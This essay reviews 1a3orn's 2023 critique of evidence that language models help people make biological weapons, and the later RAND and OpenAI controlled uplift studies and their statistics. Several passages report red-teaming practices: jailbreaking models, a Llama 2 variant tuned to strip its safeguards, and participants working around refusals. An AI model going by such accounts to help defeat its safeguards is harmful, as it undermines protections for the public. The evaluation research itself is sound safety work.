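# 1a3orn on later studies of whether language models help people make biological weapons

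## What did 1a3orn argue in 2023, and what evidence did they ask for?

Large language models are AI systems that answer questions in text, including many questions about biology. Since 2023 researchers, companies and governments have argued over whether this helps people make biological weapons, and what to do if it does. The question matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and modify. A company that keeps its weights private can train the model to refuse dangerous questions, and can withdraw the model if that fails. Once the weights are public, people with some skill can train the refusals away, and nobody can recall the copies. In 2023 most people called such models "open source", though *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that the term's meaning for AI is contentious.

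Much of the dispute is about uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a language model than with the other sources they already have. Measuring uplift takes a control group of participants who do the same task without the model, usually with internet access only. Even if everyone in a group with chatbots finds some piece of information, the uplift could be zero if they would all have found it with a search engine.

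1a3orn is a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long been interested in AI risk. In July 2023 they published *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of very short stories about AI rules that backfire. On 2 November 2023 they published *Propaganda or Science*, a long essay on the evidence that open-weight models would help bioterrorists.

### Where the citations led

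The November essay is mostly a citation check. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, had concluded that releasing the weights of some very capable models would be too dangerous, at least initially, and named biological weapons among the dangers. 1a3orn followed every citation on biological risk they could find in it. They took the paper as a proxy for the state of the evidence because, they said, many AI policy people had praised it. A commenter pointed out that those people were in fact its co-authors. One of them replied that they had merely been pleased to contribute, but that the essay's criticism of the biorisk literature, and of how strongly the paper had put its case, was valid.

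Some of the citations were only background. One of these papers described GPT-4 carrying out chemistry tasks using 17 specialised tools that human experts had built for it. 1a3orn commented that anyone able to assemble such a system probably doesn't need the language model.

The citations to AI companies were more relevant, but outsiders could not see the data behind them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had reported that biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its models. It concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor compared with internet access alone, that the effect was probably small for now, and that it might become serious within two or three years. This was the right kind of claim, because it was about uplift. But *Propaganda or Science* asks whether the experts also spent 150 hours looking for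 the same information online, what "small" means, and whether the model would still speed up a bad actor who had textbooks as well. Anthropic's post did not answer these questions. 1a3orn granted that the company's judgement was "more than zero evidence" but denied that it was enough to base policy on.

A commenter who worked at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, defended the whole field by saying that people who study these risks often hold evidence they think would be dangerous to publish. That may well be true, and it would explain why the public case looked weak. But it doesn't make the public case stronger, and the commenter admitted that someone who has misread a secret example is still wrong.

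1a3orn treated the two remaining papers as attempts at science. One was an overview without experiments. Its author called it an open question how much better language models are than search engines at teaching dangerous topics, and described the risks as "still largely speculative". The other was an experiment, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), by Emily Soice, Kevin Esvelt and three colleagues. They had three groups of students without graduate training in science ask several chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and recorded the answers. No group tried the same thing with a search engine, and according to 1a3orn the paper never discusses how much of the material a beginner could have found online. After a few searches, 1a3orn believed a beginner could have found most of it.

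Seger and colleagues cited this experiment twice. The overview, a report on catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, and a statement from a biosecurity meeting also cited it, and the policy paper relied on that statement too. Several footnotes that looked like a body of research therefore led back to one study, which could not measure uplift. The essay also noted that the funder Open Philanthropy had supported much of this work.

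### The two principles

1a3orn began with the Principle of Substitution, which requires evidence that a model gives, or will give, information that people cannot easily get elsewhere. They argued, for example, that there is no point in stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make gunpowder when people can learn it from an encyclopedia, a textbook or the novel *Blood Meridian*.

The Blocker Principle requires evidence that missing information is a significant obstacle to making a bioweapon. 1a3orn gave the example of the atomic bomb, which people can't build mostly because they lack refined uranium, so governments control uranium rather than physics textbooks. If other obstacles make up 99.9% of the difficulty of making a bioweapon and lack of knowledge makes up 0.1%, a language model can remove at most 0.1% of the difficulty. *Propaganda or Science* uses these figures only as an illustration,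 but 1a3orn thought the general picture plausible and cited a paper in which a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued that developing a working weapon is a far greater obstacle than acquiring the basic knowledge.

Both principles have weaknesses. One commenter objected to the first because small inconveniences stop a lot of people, so a model that only saves its user tedious searching could still raise the risk. 1a3orn's wording partly allows for this, since it sets aside only information that people can find elsewhere "with only a little inconvenience", but it doesn't specify how much is a little. The arithmetic behind the second principle adds up the difficulty of the steps, which doesn't suit a project that needs every step to succeed. A step that takes a tiny share of the total effort can still be the one where most people fail, and help with that step would then matter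 far more than its share suggests.

The principles also call for different kinds of study, which 1a3orn implied but did not spell out. A control group can test for substitution, but if participants only write a plan, the study doesn't show whether a model removes blockers, because a good plan may be a small part of the job. Showing that would require testing whether people with a model get further in practical work, or arguing carefully about which steps cause attempts to fail. 1a3orn regarded the two principles as a minimum. A serious policy paper would also weigh any added risk against the good that open models might do, in medicine for instance.

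1a3orn also argued that a study is evidence for a conclusion only if it could have come out the other way. Apart from Anthropic's unseen data, they could find no step in the chain of citations that might have found that open models are fine as far as biological risk goes. An experiment that records what chatbots say about pandemics, without a comparison, will produce something alarming whether the uplift is large or zero.

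### The SecureBio study and its co-author's reply

While 1a3orn was writing, some of the same researchers released a second experiment. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access...* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon in which participants, whose knowledge of biology ranged from college to graduate level, had to work out how to obtain and release a historical pandemic virus. They typed openly malicious prompts into the ordinary version of Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and into a "Spicy" version that the researchers had tuned to remove its safeguards. They could also search the web for papers that the chatbots mentioned. The researchers scored the chat logs against a checklist of the necessary information, which they had drawn up beforehand from online resources and scientific publications. Participants found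 several of the items but not all.

Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of later, more capable models, "no matter how robustly safeguarded", would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents. They anticipated the objection that the information was available elsewhere, and replied that models make it quicker to find and easier to understand, and that this ease affects what people do.

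1a3orn thought that, on this defence, the experiment served no purpose. The checklist already showed that experts could find everything online, and without a search-engine group nobody knew how much non-experts could find. If the real claim was a theoretical one about future models, it needed theoretical support, which a test of Llama 2 didn't provide. To show how little the argument from ease proves by itself, 1a3orn imagined a world in which internet search arrived only in 2020, and rewrote the researchers' paragraph with "Google search" in place of language models. The new version is just as plausible, but hardly anyone would ban search engines because of it.

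A co-author of the study, who posts on LessWrong as a_g, replied under the essay in a personal capacity. They conceded that a search-engine control would have made the study considerably more rigorous, and said the team had discussed one beforehand but decided against it. They agreed that without this control, the study did not support the assumption that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts. They also said it was not unreasonable to argue that the team could have made its main point without the experiment. A smaller disagreement remained over the "Spicy" model, which had also received extra training on published virology papers. A revised version of the study stated that this training had made no real difference. 1a3orn complained that the revision gave no grounds for this claim, while a_g maintained that the team had been able to assess it.

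a_g's main objection was that the essay treated language models as machines for repeating information, when their value lies in being "basically cheap domain experts". A beginner in a laboratory constantly has questions about which procedure to use and how to tell whether it worked. As a newcomer to synthetic biology, a_g had taken such questions to a senior graduate student, and thought a model could now probably answer them. This argument responds to both the Blocker Principle and the Principle of Substitution, since it implies that some apparent practical obstacles are really a shortage of advice. a_g also asked whether sceptics would bet that language models will have roughly zero effect on pharmaceutical or general biological research over the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons should be different. 1a3orn had been willing to imagine open models speeding up cures for cancer,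 but had not made the matching forecast about misuse.

1a3orn answered that a tutor in making a plague is unlikely to be much more useful than a tutor in biotechnology generally. They argued that nearly every harmful application has a harmless counterpart the user can ask about instead, and that someone who can't manage to rephrase the question probably won't succeed even with the model's help. They found it hard to imagine that the difference between a model that explains biotechnology and one that explains weapons biotechnology would be critical. They said that anyone proposing to stop models from teaching biotechnology at all should say so openly. They conceded that language models might speed up laboratory research in the generic way that Excel does, but thought a 40% gain for everyone, terrorists included, would probably be good for the world on balance. They mostly did not expect big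 breakthroughs to come from language models.

The answer depends on that last remark, which is a forecast, because an expert adviser for people who would otherwise have failed is much harder to dismiss than a 40% gain. The rest of the answer has a consequence for experiments that neither of them stated. If a would-be attacker can get most of the help from a company's safeguarded model by asking politely, then the danger added by open weights is the difference between an open model and a safeguarded one. Comparing an open model with internet access alone instead measures the effect of having any language model, which may be much larger.

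### Current models and future ones

The most damaging objection to the essay was that it criticized a position the paper didn't take. The commenter elifland pointed out that Seger and colleagues never recommended banning the open models of 2023. In a footnote, they state that they are not claiming existing models are already too risky, and that they make no predictions about the next generation. Another commenter noted that the paper's definition of "highly capable" models, which appears only on page 6, excludes every model available at the time. If the paper was about future models, the absence of uplift from existing ones did not count against its argument.

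1a3orn conceded part of this, writing that they should have paid more attention to the distinction between current and future models. But they thought Seger and colleagues were unclear about it too, making factual claims about models that might be indefinitely far off while recommending policies to begin soon. Taken literally, the footnote reduced the advice to the indisputable point that a model shouldn't be released if its risks outweigh its benefits. Yet on page 8, Seger and colleagues called it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to bring about specific extreme risks. The two positions are compatible, since one can prepare for something without predicting it, but a legislator who read page 8 would probably think Seger and colleagues did have a view about the next generation.

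Another commenter agreed that there was little evidence against the models available at the time, but warned 1a3orn not to base a case against future bans on how poor those models were. 1a3orn replied that they would argue differently if their main aim were to oppose such bans. They described the essay as "my critique of the state of the argument" and said people were not providing good evidence, but were pointing to things that would be true even if open models were perfectly harmless. Elsewhere in the thread, they accepted that if future open models did contribute substantially to the risk of something like covid, that would be part of a good argument for banning them. They also accepted that models able to help a lot with curing cancer would be more likely to help with bioterrorism than other models.

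1a3orn's central claim was about what other people had shown by November 2023, which no later experiment can change. If a controlled test of a 2023 model had found large uplift, it would have counted against 1a3orn's hunch that beginners could find most of the material online, but the experiments by Soice and Gopal and their colleagues would still have lacked control groups. A null result, meaning no statistically significant difference between the groups, would have fitted the hunch. It would not have undermined the main advice of Seger and colleagues, who had not claimed that the models of 2023 were already too risky to release, and it would not have shown that open models are safe in general.

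Such a result also goes out of date quickly. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the best open-weight models have been about six months behind the best closed ones for several years. On that estimate, a model that anyone can download will match the leading companies' current private models in about six months. a_g had ended their first reply by hoping that more rigorous studies, including some from the research organisation RAND, would make the risks clearer in the coming months.

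## What did 1a3orn say about RAND's study, and what did RAND find?

RAND, a nonprofit organisation that does research for policymakers, was already running the kind of experiment that 1a3orn found missing. In its interim report, published in October 2023, RAND described an experiment in which some teams would plan a biological attack using a language model and the internet, and others using only the internet. A commenter on *Propaganda or Science* asked 1a3orn what they thought of the method, and noted that RAND had no results yet. RAND announced the results in a newsletter dated 25 January 2024, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), so the exchange probably took place within twelve weeks of the essay.

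1a3orn called the design unrealistic. RAND limited the teams to English-language sources and ruled out the dark web and print materials. 1a3orn emphasized the ban on print because it excluded textbooks. They argued that language models have learned from textbooks, even if companies hide their data sources. Only the teams with a model therefore had something close to a textbook. 1a3orn also found the blinding "really unclear". In a study like this, blinding mainly means that the people who judge the plans don't know which teams had a model. 1a3orn called the study "a gesture at the kind of thing you'd want to do", but said it wouldn't make sense to trust it.

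1a3orn then turned to RAND's connections. Its president, Jason Matheny, sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. 1a3orn added that RAND had received $15 million from Open Philanthropy, which is closely associated with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They also said that Matheny was part of the "EA blob" that some readers believed had funded the earlier studies. 1a3orn didn't know how much this should matter, but bet that it was more than nothing.

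The commenter defended RAND's restrictions, which RAND had explained as a way to keep the teams consistent, as a reasonable tradeoff even for someone who would have chosen differently. Textbooks are generally available online now, though the interim report didn't make clear whether teams could use paid material. The commenter also liked the amount of work involved, which was much closer to a real plot than a brief attempt to get a chatbot to answer one question. RAND also had a control group, for which 1a3orn gave it little credit, although the lack of one had been their main complaint about everyone else.

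### The experiment

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports the results of RAND's study, which mainly compared twelve teams of three researchers. Each team was meant to include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. The teams played a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, or a private military company. In each of these four scenarios, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model RAND calls LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. RAND assigned the teams at random and did not name the models, which dated from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a detailed plan, with up to 80 hours per member.

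Four experts in biology and four in security judged the plans on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored each plan before a two-day meeting, heard the reasons for the lowest and highest scores, and then scored it again. RAND combined the final scores for biological feasibility (B) and operational feasibility (O) into a viability score, √(B × O). This is a geometric mean, which gives a lower result when the two scores are far apart, since good logistics can't make up for biology that doesn't work. A plan with 3 on both counts gets 3.0, while one with 5 and 1 gets 2.2.

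The twelve plans received these viability scores:

| Scenario | Internet only | LLM A and internet | LLM B and internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the control group (p = 0.87), which means that if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 87% of the time. Teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25), and teams with either model scored 0.22 points lower overall (p = 0.64). None of these p-values is close to 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

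RAND also scored biology and operations separately. In biology, which is what most people worry about, teams with either model scored lower on average than the control group, by 0.50 points for LLM A and 1.00 for LLM B. The result closest to showing uplift was in operations, where LLM A's teams averaged 0.88 points more than the control group (p = 0.14). Mouton and colleagues thought this could well be random, since teams with a model scored higher in only one of the four comparisons.

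RAND also ran three extra teams, all with access to a language model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all fifteen. The third was very experienced with language models, including jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer questions it would normally refuse. Its members lacked expertise in biology or operations, but they got the highest score, 5.24.

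RAND's examination of the chat logs suggested that the team owed its success in biology mainly to diligent reading of the academic literature rather than to the model, and that it didn't need jailbreaks for the central tactics of its plan. Its score is also hard to compare with the others. Only four experts judged the plan, outside the formal process, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put this team behind the LLM A team in the second scenario.

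### From troubling answers to scores

The chat logs contained the kind of material that had made the earlier studies alarming. Mouton and colleagues describe four exchanges in which a model gave what they call "unfortunate" answers, some only after a jailbreak. But when they checked other sources, they found that the answers generally mirrored what was already on the internet, including public health websites. They found no "harmful" answers, which they defined as those that could substantially increase the danger a malicious person poses.

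This applies the Principle of Substitution. RAND had defined a "meaningful operational advantage" as useful information that isn't otherwise readily accessible, which is almost the same requirement. The result also shows why 1a3orn was right to insist on a comparison. Researchers who looked only at the logs could have published the four exchanges and warned that chatbots were helping people plan attacks. RAND had such transcripts too, but the teams that produced them did no better than the teams without a model.

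The study is less informative about 1a3orn's other requirement, the Blocker Principle, because nobody had to carry out a plan. Mouton and colleagues expected the laboratory work to be harder than the planning. They pointed out that only 36 of the 209,706 attacks in a terrorism database covering fifty years used a biological weapon, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero. These figures fit 1a3orn's guess that information is not the main obstacle, but they come from historical records, not the experiment. Even as plans, none of the fifteen counted as satisfactory on RAND's scale.

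### How much the null result can bear

Mouton and colleagues were mostly careful in describing their findings, writing that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". They gave three possible reasons for finding no difference: the participants may have been poor stand-ins for real attackers, the design may have prevented anyone from developing a realistic plan, or planning a biological attack may simply be very hard. Either of the first two could produce a null result even if the models were dangerous.

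They also estimated that the study could have detected a difference of about one point on the 9-point scale, but that they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect one of 0.22. The scores in the table give a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. For LLM A alone, the interval extends almost two points in either direction. The average plan scored 3.5, so an improvement of nearly two points would be a lot of uplift.

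So some of the report's language is too strong. Its key findings describe attack planning as "beyond" the models' "capability frontier", and the conclusion adds that the study didn't measure how far beyond the frontier it lies, "only that it does". A null result from twelve teams can't establish that it lies beyond the frontier at all. The publicity made a stronger claim. Walsh (2024), in an article that discusses the limitations of such studies, quotes the conclusion as "large language models do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. 1a3orn had complained that alarming summaries of experiments claimed more than the experiments showed, and the same complaint applies to this reassuring summary.

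### Which way each flaw pushes

1a3orn offered the ban on print materials as a reason to distrust RAND's study, without knowing what it would find. If models have absorbed the textbooks, taking them away from everyone hurts the control group most, which should make the models look more useful than they are. This could have explained a finding of uplift. But RAND found no uplift, so the ban can't explain the result and is a reason to trust it slightly more.

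The extra strength is probably small because, as the commenter noted, much of what is in textbooks is online, and the team with the highest score relied on academic papers. The limit to English-language sources works in the same direction, but only to the extent that models pass on what they learned in other languages. The ban on the dark web may not favour either side.

The small number of teams, by contrast, made the study more likely to find nothing. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences in the researchers' skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to a model, and with one team per cell of the table, the study couldn't average those differences out. In the fourth scenario, for example, the internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of the exercise, and its plan had the lowest score in the control group. Without that scenario, the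 teams using LLM A go from 0.12 points ahead of the control group to 0.25 points behind. If one uncooperative team can change the sign of the result, the study won't reliably detect a modest effect.

The choice of participants probably also made a null result more likely, at least if the worry is about beginners. Most teams had someone who knew biology and could read a scientific paper, so they had less to gain from the tutoring that a_g, the SecureBio co-author, had described. The two extra teams without much biology were closer to the people a_g had in mind, but there was no similar team with only the internet, so nobody can tell whether the model helped them. They did badly, but might have done even worse without it. The long deadline may have had a similar effect. One team said that LLM A "just saves time", and saving time matters less to people who have 80 hours each and a professional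 duty to finish than to someone less committed, who might have given up without the model.

1a3orn's objection about blinding was fair, and the results report did not resolve it. The report describes the scoring at length but doesn't state whether the judges knew which teams had used a model. It would have been useful to know, because four of the eight judges worked at RAND or were affiliated with Gryphon Scientific, the two organisations that supplied all the participants. If the judges did know, it isn't clear which way this biased the scores. If they expected models to be dangerous, they may have scored those plans too generously, which would again make the null result stronger. If they expected models to be useless, the bias would go the other way.

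### Refusals and open weights

1a3orn's comment doesn't mention the study's most serious limitation, which is that both models had safeguards. LLM A refused many detailed questions, especially about biology, and sent its users back to the internet, so its teams worked largely as the control group did. One of them said the model was "hard to even use as a research assistant" and that they had "defaulted to using Google instead". Mouton and colleagues thought the refusals probably explained why LLM A's teams scored about the same as the control group.

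Testing with the safeguards on is right for a company deciding whether its chatbot is safe to offer to the public, but not for a decision about open weights, because users can remove the safeguards. RAND didn't test any model without safeguards or any fine-tuned model (one trained further for a purpose). Mouton and colleagues noted that such models might be less capable for now, but that later ones could be both more capable and less restricted.

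Refusals could even strengthen the case against open weights. Suppose a safeguarded model gives an attacker nothing because it refuses, but would help a great deal without its safeguards. A study like RAND's would find a null result and would not measure the help available without safeguards, and all of the danger would come from releasing the weights. RAND's experience with LLM A also counts somewhat against 1a3orn's argument that an attacker can get most of the help from a safeguarded model by rephrasing the question. The teams had jailbreaking instructions and plenty of time to rephrase, and one of them still found the model "really hard to jailbreak".

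LLM B's results suggest that refusals weren't the only reason the models of 2023 failed to help, and that wrong answers were another. LLM B discussed biological attacks more readily, and one team reported that they could "easily get around its safeguards", yet its teams scored lower than the control group. They complained about inconsistent answers and the time it took to check them, rather than about refusals. Users' impressions of how useful a model is can also be unreliable. The LLM B team in the first scenario was pleased with the model and said it had got what it needed, but its plan received the lowest score of the twelve. But four teams with a partly cooperative model are a poor substitute for a test of an unrestricted one, and a later model could answer just as readily and make fewer mistakes.

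### Did the funding decide the answer?

The essay's harshest charge was that Open Philanthropy was paying for research that was "always going to give the same result". 1a3orn listed grants of about $1.4 million to SecureBio, at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. They considered two explanations. In the innocent one, Open Philanthropy really wanted to know whether open models were dangerous, but the studies lacked control groups and policy papers then misrepresented them. In the other, Open Philanthropy "got what they paid for", which was citations supporting a ban it already wanted. 1a3orn said the truth could be somewhere in between, and later accepted a commenter's version that involved less intent. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where someone shared the essay as *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism*,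 a commenter thought this was by far its most important claim, since either explanation would reflect badly on the funder.

Several people doubted it. One, who had spent a year and a half at a research organisation funded by Open Philanthropy, could think of only one project that the funder had requested, and guessed that it had never asked anyone to study open models and biological weapons. The same person added that Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where the researcher whose paper 1a3orn had cited to show that knowledge is not the main obstacle was based. Another commenter, Smith, pointed to other work funded by Open Philanthropy, which argued that AI is not an important contributor to biological risk and that controlling access is not an effective way to reduce that risk, because the limiting factors are real-world data and logistics, which AI doesn't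 change.

A funder that only wanted citations to support a ban would have had little reason to pay for this work. But 1a3orn also complained that reassuring research got no attention, and these examples don't address that. 1a3orn had found no mention of the Future of Humanity Institute paper on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum or even the institute's own website.

RAND is a better test of whether connections like these determine what a study finds, because 1a3orn had named it as part of the network before the results came out. Its president had also published an article in the Washington Post in August 2023 about how to regulate powerful AI models. If such connections decided the result, RAND should have found uplift, but it prominently reported none. The result wasn't ignored either. Lizka (2024) summarised the study for the Effective Altruism Forum on 26 January, a day after RAND's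 newsletter, in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, a title that was if anything too reassuring.

This is good evidence, though from only one case, against the idea that the network would only produce or publicise alarming results. The results report says the study was funded by gifts from RAND's supporters and income from operations, which doesn't show whether any of the money came from Open Philanthropy. The connection with Anthropic is also hard to interpret. A finding of uplift would have supported the company's public warnings, but a finding that models with safeguards don't help attackers is convenient for any company that sells them, as Anthropic does.

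RAND has since published more worrying conclusions. Brent and McKelvey, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the RAND researcher Steph Guerra says that AI's abilities in biology are advancing very fast, but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". The models had improved a great deal since summer 2023, and an honest organisation would also have changed its mind if they had become dangerous, though someone who distrusts RAND could see the 2025 paper as a return to the expected message.

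The essay's evidence for the charge was actually about how the experiments were designed. The earlier experiments would have looked alarming no matter who funded them, while RAND's could have produced either alarming or reassuring results.

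## Did OpenAI's 2024 test meet the standard 1a3orn had set?

Six days after RAND's newsletter, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a larger controlled study of its model GPT-4. The researchers made nearly the same complaint as 1a3orn, that earlier work had not compared chatbots with the internet, and counted RAND's study as the only exception.

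OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Anyone in the internet-only group who used a chatbot or a search engine's built-in AI could be disqualified. Participants worked alone in supervised sessions of up to five hours, writing answers to five research tasks. Gryphon Scientific, which had also taken part in RAND's study, designed one task for each stage of making a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.

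OpenAI measured accuracy (whether an answer included all the key steps), completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out), innovation, time taken and how difficult participants found the task. An expert from Gryphon scored the first three from 1 to 10, and a second expert confirmed the scores. Neither knew who had used the model. 1a3orn had found the blinding in RAND's design unclear, but OpenAI described its own explicitly. The blinding may not have worked perfectly, since answers written with GPT-4 tended to be longer and a grader could have guessed why.

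| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-4 | Research-only, no refusals | Standard, with safeguards |
| Average gain in accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Average gain in completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant by OpenAI's analysis, and the company concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift". OpenAI was wary of the completeness scores because a chatbot produces a lot of text, while someone using a search engine may find a detail but not write it down.

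The experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as the students, but the study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of removing the model's safeguards. The experts who used GPT-4 all had a version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students who used it all had the standard version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts', and some students spent a lot of time trying to get around the safeguards.

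### The dispute over the correction

A footnote in OpenAI's report makes the null result look much less secure. According to the footnote, the difference would have been statistically significant if the researchers had tested only total accuracy. (It doesn't specify whether this applies to the experts, the students or both.) The difference was no longer significant after the Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each test when researchers run many at once.

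If a model has no effect at all, a single test at the usual threshold of 0.05 still has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and fifty independent tests have a 92% chance of at least one. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI compared its groups on five measures for each of five tasks, among both experts and students, which makes fifty comparisons. If OpenAI counted them all, a p-value had to be below 0.001 to be statistically significant.

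Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued in his newsletter that this was the wrong test. In his view, the correction is for fishing expeditions, in which a scientist with no clear hypothesis tries many correlations and reports the one that happens to look interesting. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that a language model makes people more accurate, and testing one hypothesis needs no correction. Marcus guessed that the mistake was honest, but thought it had hidden a result that should worry people. He also noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which is as unlikely as five coins all landing tails (1 in 32).

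Walsh also said that public criticism of the study centered on the correction. But one of Marcus's readers thought he was completely wrong about this. The reader argued that OpenAI had to correct for the dozens of outcomes it had reported, and that using tiny samples without such corrections had caused psychology's replication crisis, in which many published findings failed to hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments.

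OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered Marcus, though it had already conceded part of his point in its report. It warned there that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false positives, whereas a false negative could do far more harm in testing for danger. Given that view, it was odd for OpenAI to guard so strictly against false positives.

Marcus has the stronger argument on the main question. The Bonferroni correction makes sense for someone searching fifty comparisons for a striking one, and even then it is stricter than necessary when the measures overlap, as accuracy and completeness surely do. The reader's complaint still has some merit, because researchers justify an uncorrected test by naming the main outcome before they see the data, and OpenAI doesn't report having done so. Total accuracy is the natural choice, but that is easier to say after learning that it was significant.

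The argument from coins is weaker because the same people did all five tasks. If the experts who got GPT-4 happened to be slightly better biologists, all five results would lean the same way. Together, the accuracy scores are suggestive but not strong evidence that the unrestricted model helped experts a little with this kind of question. They don't show that it made no difference.

### One expert against four

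Marcus pointed to another result, from the formulation task. OpenAI had treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a reason for concern. Of the 25 experts with GPT-4, 4 reached that score, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. Marcus said the experts with GPT-4 were four times more likely to succeed, and found it shocking that neither OpenAI nor the press had remarked on this.

Five of the 50 experts succeeded, four of them in the group with GPT-4. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts like these, shows that this split is only weak evidence that the model helped. If the model had no effect, the same five would have succeeded anyway, and only luck would have decided which group each was in. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five people from 50. In 53,130 of them all five come from the GPT-4 group, and in another 316,250 exactly four do. The chance of a split at least as favourable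 to the model as the real one is therefore 369,380 / 2,118,760, or about 17%. Counting equally lopsided splits in the other direction doubles this to a two-sided p-value of about 0.35, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

With only five successes, no result could have been significant on this test. Even if all five had been in the GPT-4 group and none in the control group, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.0502. OpenAI used Barnard's exact test, which is usually a bit more sensitive, and also found no significant difference on any task.

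This is a problem of statistical power, the chance that a study of a given size detects an effect that really exists. Suppose GPT-4 raises an expert's chance of reaching the threshold from 4% to 16%. With 25 people in each group, Fisher's test would give a significant result only about 11% of the time, and a Bonferroni correction would lower that further. OpenAI would have needed around 110 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

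The same arithmetic also undermines the alarming reading. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.5 to 33, so the data are consistent with GPT-4 halving an expert's chances of success or multiplying them by about 33. If one more expert had succeeded without GPT-4, the ratio would have fallen from four to two. Marcus also picked this task out of five after seeing the results, a kind of selection the Bonferroni correction is meant to discourage. But he made a sound suggestion to repeat the experiment with more experts and a single test announced in advance.

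A null result from a sample this small can rule out a dramatic effect. If GPT-4 had raised the success rate from 4% to 50%, Fisher's test would have detected it about 97% of the time. But a null result can't distinguish among no effect, a modest effect and even some large ones, and OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect "only very large effect sizes". The phrase "at most a mild uplift" is too strong, because failing to reach significance doesn't set an upper limit on the effect.

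The scoring may have further reduced the test's statistical power. A participant who missed an early step got no points for more advanced steps in that category, because in reality the mistake would have ruined them. But as Walsh pointed out, someone who made one early error and got everything else right would score much like someone who knew nothing. This adds a lot of random variation to the scores, which makes small differences harder to detect.

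### Experts who scored like students

Some LessWrong readers were puzzled that the experts in the study had done little better than the students. One suggested that, taken at face value, this meant expert knowledge of biology isn't much use for making a weapon, in which case nobody needs to worry about chatbots supplying it. The same reader also suggested that the test might have measured the gap badly, that the relevant knowledge might be too specialised for an ordinary biology PhD to cover, or that models might help in some other way, such as by making people quicker or better at planning.

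OpenAI's own account suggests that it measured the gap between students and experts badly. Its students were more educated and experienced than it had intended, with a median age of 25, and it declined to draw conclusions from comparing them with the experts. The students must also have started out behind the experts on at least magnification and formulation, because access to GPT-4 brought them up to the level of experts without it.

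Later that year, OpenAI again tested how much a model helped experts and novices answer questions about biological threats, this time for its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on a newer model. It rated the risk as low. A LessWrong post about the report, also called *GPT-4o system card*, said that OpenAI's graph showed a clear boost for users that the report's text didn't mention, and that it was still puzzling that novices scored about as well as experts.

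A useful test of dangerous ability should give much higher scores to people who have more of it. A biologist with years of laboratory experience is surely more capable of making a biological weapon than a student who has taken one course. If they score about the same, the test is probably measuring something they share, such as the ability to look things up and write a clear summary. An extra 0.88 points on such a test could mean very little in practice, or the test could be missing the kind of help that matters most.

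### The two principles

The rest of this section applies the standard in *Propaganda or Science* to OpenAI's study. It does not report 1a3orn's opinion of the study.

The study does well on the Principle of Substitution. The control group could use search engines, databases, articles and their own knowledge, so the comparison measured only what GPT-4 added. People with GPT-4 also visited fewer web pages per question, substituting the model for some of their browsing.

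The study also tested the argument from ease that Gopal and colleagues had fallen back on. OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time, and participants who had it didn't find the tasks any easier. This is weak evidence against the argument. Each task took only about 20 to 30 minutes, and Walsh mentions that OpenAI paid experts $100 an hour, so they had no reason to rush. A person working alone for months might value the convenience more. The GPT-4 in the study also couldn't browse the web or use other tools.

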